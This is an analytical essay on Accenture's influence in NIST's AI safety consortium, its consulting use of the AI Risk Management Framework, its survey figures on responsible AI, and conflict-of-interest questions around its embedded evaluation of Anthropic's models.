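### Should companies help write the tests?

NIST's officials have consistently defended a broad membership. Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST when the consortium began, argued that the agency had to work with people "at the intersection of the technical and the applied" because the technology was changing fast. Accenture fits that description and would know, for instance, whether a call centre has time to run the tests that NIST's scientists design. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said the consortium would help connect the institute's research with the wider community. Craig Burkhardt, the deputy director, made a similar case in 2026 for drawing on the community's "interests and capabilities."

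The members' commercial interests are also a problem. At the December 2024 meeting, Locascio praised members for "selflessly working with one another and with the government." That description is generous, since they include companies that sell AI and companies that sell advice about it. Developers benefit from tests their models already pass, and consultancies benefit from standards that clients find important but can't apply without help. These interests can matter even when members act in good faith, because people tend to sincerely believe that everyone needs what they are good at.

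Nobody prominent seems to have pressed this objection against the consortium. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised NIST in December 2023 for a lack of transparency, but their complaint was about research grants connected with the institute, not corporate influence. Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier led AI work at Accenture, told VentureBeat that the institute was "an unfunded mandate." This is a related problem, because an agency without money has to rely on its members' staff, and the richest members have the most staff to lend.

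A wide membership helps because Accenture has to compete for influence with its rivals, its clients and the groups that speak for people affected by AI. But although all members pay the same $1,000 for a seat, they differ in how much staff time they can spare. Accenture could send a different specialist to each of the six task groups, while a small charity might have only one person with limited time to attend. Some groups that could counterbalance Accenture are also missing from the October 2026 member list. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society and the AFL-CIO's technology institute were on the 2024 list but are not on the later one, which does include the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the World Privacy Forum.

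Publishing who proposed what would be the stronger safeguard. The overlap between Accenture's and ITI's requests on human baselines is visible only because NIST posted both letters. If both organizations had made the same request in a task group, NIST's staff might have taken it as two independent opinions, and nobody outside the group could have corrected them.

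## How Accenture uses NIST's framework in advising clients

Accenture has been frank with NIST about its commercial interest in the AI RMF. In its letter on the second draft, Accenture (2022) predicted that governments would eventually require organisations to do much of what the framework and the Playbook describe. It wrote that prompt attention to both documents "is in our commercial interests" and offered to help NIST promote them.

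A bank that expects a rule in two years will pay for help now, and a consultancy that already knows NIST's voluntary framework can offer that help before its rivals do. Accenture also told NIST that early movers would win customers and investors' confidence, which gives clients a reason to pay even if the rule never comes.

Accenture particularly wanted NIST to reach senior executives. It thought the draft Playbook suited technologists, so it proposed separate guidance for lawyers and executives, events with the Business Roundtable (an association of American chief executives) and an "ever-changing promotional campaign." This was reasonable because little of what NIST describes under Govern can happen unless senior people agree to it. They also sign consulting contracts, so the campaign would have reached the people most able to hire Accenture.

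### From four pillars to five offerings

Accenture had a framework of its own before NIST did. Accenture's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2021), which it sent three months before NIST released even a concept paper, described a Responsible AI framework with four pillars:

- principles and governance: guiding principles, and the roles and processes that put them into effect
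- risk, policy and control: compliance with regulations on data and AI ethics
- technology and enablers: tools and techniques to support the work
- culture and training: teaching employees to use all this in their daily jobs

Accenture's pillars mostly concern how an organisation runs itself, which NIST covers under Govern. None corresponds closely to Map, although Accenture separately recommended risk triage, which partly overlaps with it.

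By May 2024 Accenture had widened its range of services, offering to help clients write policies, assess risks and test systems, and to train their boards of directors. It also introduced managed services, in which it monitors a client's AI systems. A client that buys this service hands over part of the work that NIST describes under Manage, but must still decide what to do when Accenture reports a fault.

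That August, Accenture (2024) announced a Responsible AI platform with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The platform was meant to help executives assess how ready their organisation was for AI and screen AI uses for risk, using data from several industries. The table compares the platform's five offerings with NIST's four functions. Accenture doesn't make this comparison, and the matches are an interpretation of very short descriptions.

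| Accenture's offering | Closest NIST functions | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and principles | Govern | Both cover policies and responsibilities |
| AI risk assessment | Map and Measure | Finding the risks of a use, then estimating their size |
| Systemic responsible AI testing and risk mitigation | Measure and Manage | Testing, then acting on the results |
| Monitoring and compliance support | Measure and Manage | Watching systems in use, though legal compliance fits better under Govern |
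| Enterprise impact, including workforce, sustainability, and privacy and security | No single function | NIST spreads these subjects across the framework |

The first four offerings roughly follow NIST's order, and they resemble the AI RMF more than the 2021 pillars did. Accenture says that it started an internal programme in 2022 that tracked where the company used AI, established what each use was for, assessed and reduced the risks, and monitored systems after deployment. It therefore seems to have had most of the sequence before NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, though perhaps not before the first draft in March 2022. This makes it less likely that Accenture reorganised its services around the published framework. The sequence is also close to what any careful organisation would do, since people have to know about a system before they can test it.

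In August 2022, Accenture told NIST that both drafts of the framework were "directly in-line" with its approach to Responsible AI. Accenture was claiming that the drafts matched its existing practice, not that it had adopted NIST's framework.

### Explicit use and mere resemblance

Suppose a hospital hires Accenture to list all its AI systems. If Accenture labels the list as evidence for Govern 1.6, the AI RMF subcategory on inventories, it has used the framework. Without the label, nobody could tell from the list whether Accenture started from the AI RMF, the EU AI Act or its own methods.

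By that test, there is little public evidence that Accenture uses NIST's framework in advising clients. In its May 2024 announcement, Accenture named the EU AI Act but not NIST. In August it promised "industry standards for responsible AI" without identifying any. In May 2026, Accenture (2026) advertised a service to help federal agencies use OpenAI's technology, which includes "governance frameworks" designed for government data and compliance. The AI RMF would be a more natural choice for federal agencies than for other clients, but "governance frameworks" could refer to many other frameworks.

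Accenture's clearest statement about NIST and its clients came in 2019, when it wrote that it advised clients to take part in collaborative efforts "such as the NIST process." This was advice to help NIST write standards, not to use the AI RMF, which didn't exist yet.

In its 2019 submission, Accenture said its AI platform had cryptography validated under a different NIST standard, FIPS 140-2, which covers hardware and software that encrypt data. Accredited laboratories test these products and NIST lists the ones that pass, so a client can check the claim. NIST doesn't certify anyone's use of the AI RMF, so a consultancy gains less by naming it than by naming a standard that comes with a certificate. This may be one reason Accenture left the AI RMF out of its announcements.

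There seems to be no public case of Accenture applying the AI RMF for a client and reporting the results. Such cases may well exist in private, since consulting contracts are usually confidential and clients have little reason to publicise the faults an adviser found in their systems.

In 2021, Accenture asked NIST for examples of AI risk management maturity models, which grade how far an organisation has progressed. In June 2026, it released an AI Adoption Maturity Model with Carnegie Mellon University. That model could plausibly draw on the AI RMF, but this is unconfirmed.

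### Accenture as its own client

The best-documented example is Accenture's management of its own AI. The case study *Accenture's blueprint for responsible AI* describes a compliance programme that covers the company's internal systems and its work with clients, partners and suppliers.

The company first briefed its leaders, set up a governance structure and formed a team from several disciplines. It then made a preliminary assessment of its risks, reviewed the relevant regulation and enforcement, and created a process for screening AI uses. Next it built controls into its systems, developed testing tools and set standards for purchasing AI. Finally, it began monitoring AI uses after deployment and checking whether the programme itself worked. The purchasing standards are probably more important than they sound, because a buyer has the most power to demand information from a developer before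 signing the contract.

The programme is based on seven principles. NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and most of the subjects overlap. But NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics, while Accenture lists accuracy third in a principle mainly about disclosing AI use and helping people understand it. Accenture also has principles on sustainability and on AI's impact on humans, which aren't among NIST's seven. Accenture doesn't mention NIST in the case study, and if it had built its principles from NIST's list, it would probably have given more prominence to whether a system works.

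Accenture reports that it created mandatory ethics and compliance training for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with AI, about 4% of its workforce in May 2024. It gives no results from the controls themselves, such as how many AI uses it screened, how many it classed as high risk, or whether it ever abandoned one. A prospective client would want to know this, because Accenture's description doesn't show whether the programme ever rejects a use.

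Accenture calls this "a program that fits all businesses." It gave NIST more careful advice in 2021, saying that banks should fit AI into their existing, well-developed risk processes, while organisations in less regulated fields would often need to build new ones. A company with 200 employees may not have the people for a separate programme team.

### How many companies practise responsible AI?

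Accenture uses survey figures to show that clients need this kind of help. In August 2022 it told NIST that 69% of companies had started implementing responsible AI practices but only 6% had "operationalized their capabilities to be responsible by design." In 2024 it said only 2% of companies had fully operationalised responsible AI across their organisation. Accenture published the 2% figure in both of that year's announcements and in the case study, where it explains that the companies classified themselves. It gave no sample size or survey method in any of these sources or in the letter to NIST.

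The reported share of companies doing the job properly fell from 6% to 2% in two years, probably because Accenture asked a harder question the second time. A company can make its AI "responsible by design" in some departments without having done so "fully" and everywhere. Generative AI had also spread in the meantime, leaving companies with more systems to control. Chance alone probably wouldn't explain the fall. If each survey had covered 1,000 randomly chosen companies (an invented number), the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points on the 6% and 0.9 on the 2%.

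Accenture's *Responsible AI From Risk Mitigation to Value Creation* describes a fully developed capability as one that an organisation runs "as a platform" and that anticipates risks, engages with outside AI vendors and "shapes new standards." A hospital that tested every AI system it owned and fixed every fault it found would not meet this description unless it also shaped standards. Accenture, which sells a platform and writes to NIST about standards, fits it unusually well. If the 2% figure depends on a similarly strict definition, many more companies than that could have their AI under adequate control. However, companies tend to overrate themselves in surveys, which would make the true figure lower.

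Accenture's *Responsible AI* estimates that a company that becomes a pioneer in responsible AI will increase its AI-related revenue by 18% on average, although most of the companies surveyed were less prepared than they would like. Nobody has measured this increase by comparing companies before and after they adopted these practices. Even if pioneers do earn more, the reason may be that they are better run.

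Accenture sells services to fix the shortfall it reports. The figures may still be right, and it would be surprising if most companies had already finished this work. But a client should ask to see the questionnaire before using the figures to justify a budget.

### Evaluating Anthropic

In September 2026 Accenture took on the assessment of Anthropic, the frontier AI company that develops Claude. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the model evaluations. The evaluators will be embedded, meaning they come from outside but work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They will attack the models to find weaknesses, test the safeguards and assess alignment, which is roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Embedded evaluators can also watch a model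 during training and question staff, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). Other developers may need evaluators too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

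The obvious objection is that Accenture isn't independent. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Under an earlier commercial partnership, the two companies agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products around Claude. If Faculty, which Accenture owns, found a serious fault in a Claude model, its report could hurt sales of products that Accenture had helped to design. Accenture also works with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, so either a favourable or an unfavourable report on Claude could draw suspicion.

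On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Rumman Chowdhury, formerly of Accenture. One condition is that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the AI companies they assess. The paper doesn't name Accenture, but Accenture seems to fail this condition.

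Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture itself, but said that neither exists yet. In October it added that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet this standard more easily than the one in the open letter, because a large company can do a lot of business with a customer without depending on it. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about $270 for each of the roughly 750,000 people Accenture employed in 2024. But Faculty, Accenture's much smaller subsidiary, could come to depend on the contract.

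Anthropic also uses other evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. If METR and Faculty examined the same model and reached different conclusions, the disagreement would help outsiders judge both evaluators, but only if outsiders learned of it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

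No NIST guidance appears to govern the arrangement. Anthropic said in its September announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The open letter's signatories offered AEF-1, a set of terms that METR and SecureBio have begun to adopt, as an example of what such standards could contain. The AI RMF has one relevant outcome under Measure, that independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, take part in regular assessments. NIST doesn't say there who should pay the assessors or what other business they may do with the developer. Anthropic could achieve that outcome with its own staff if they hadn't built the model.
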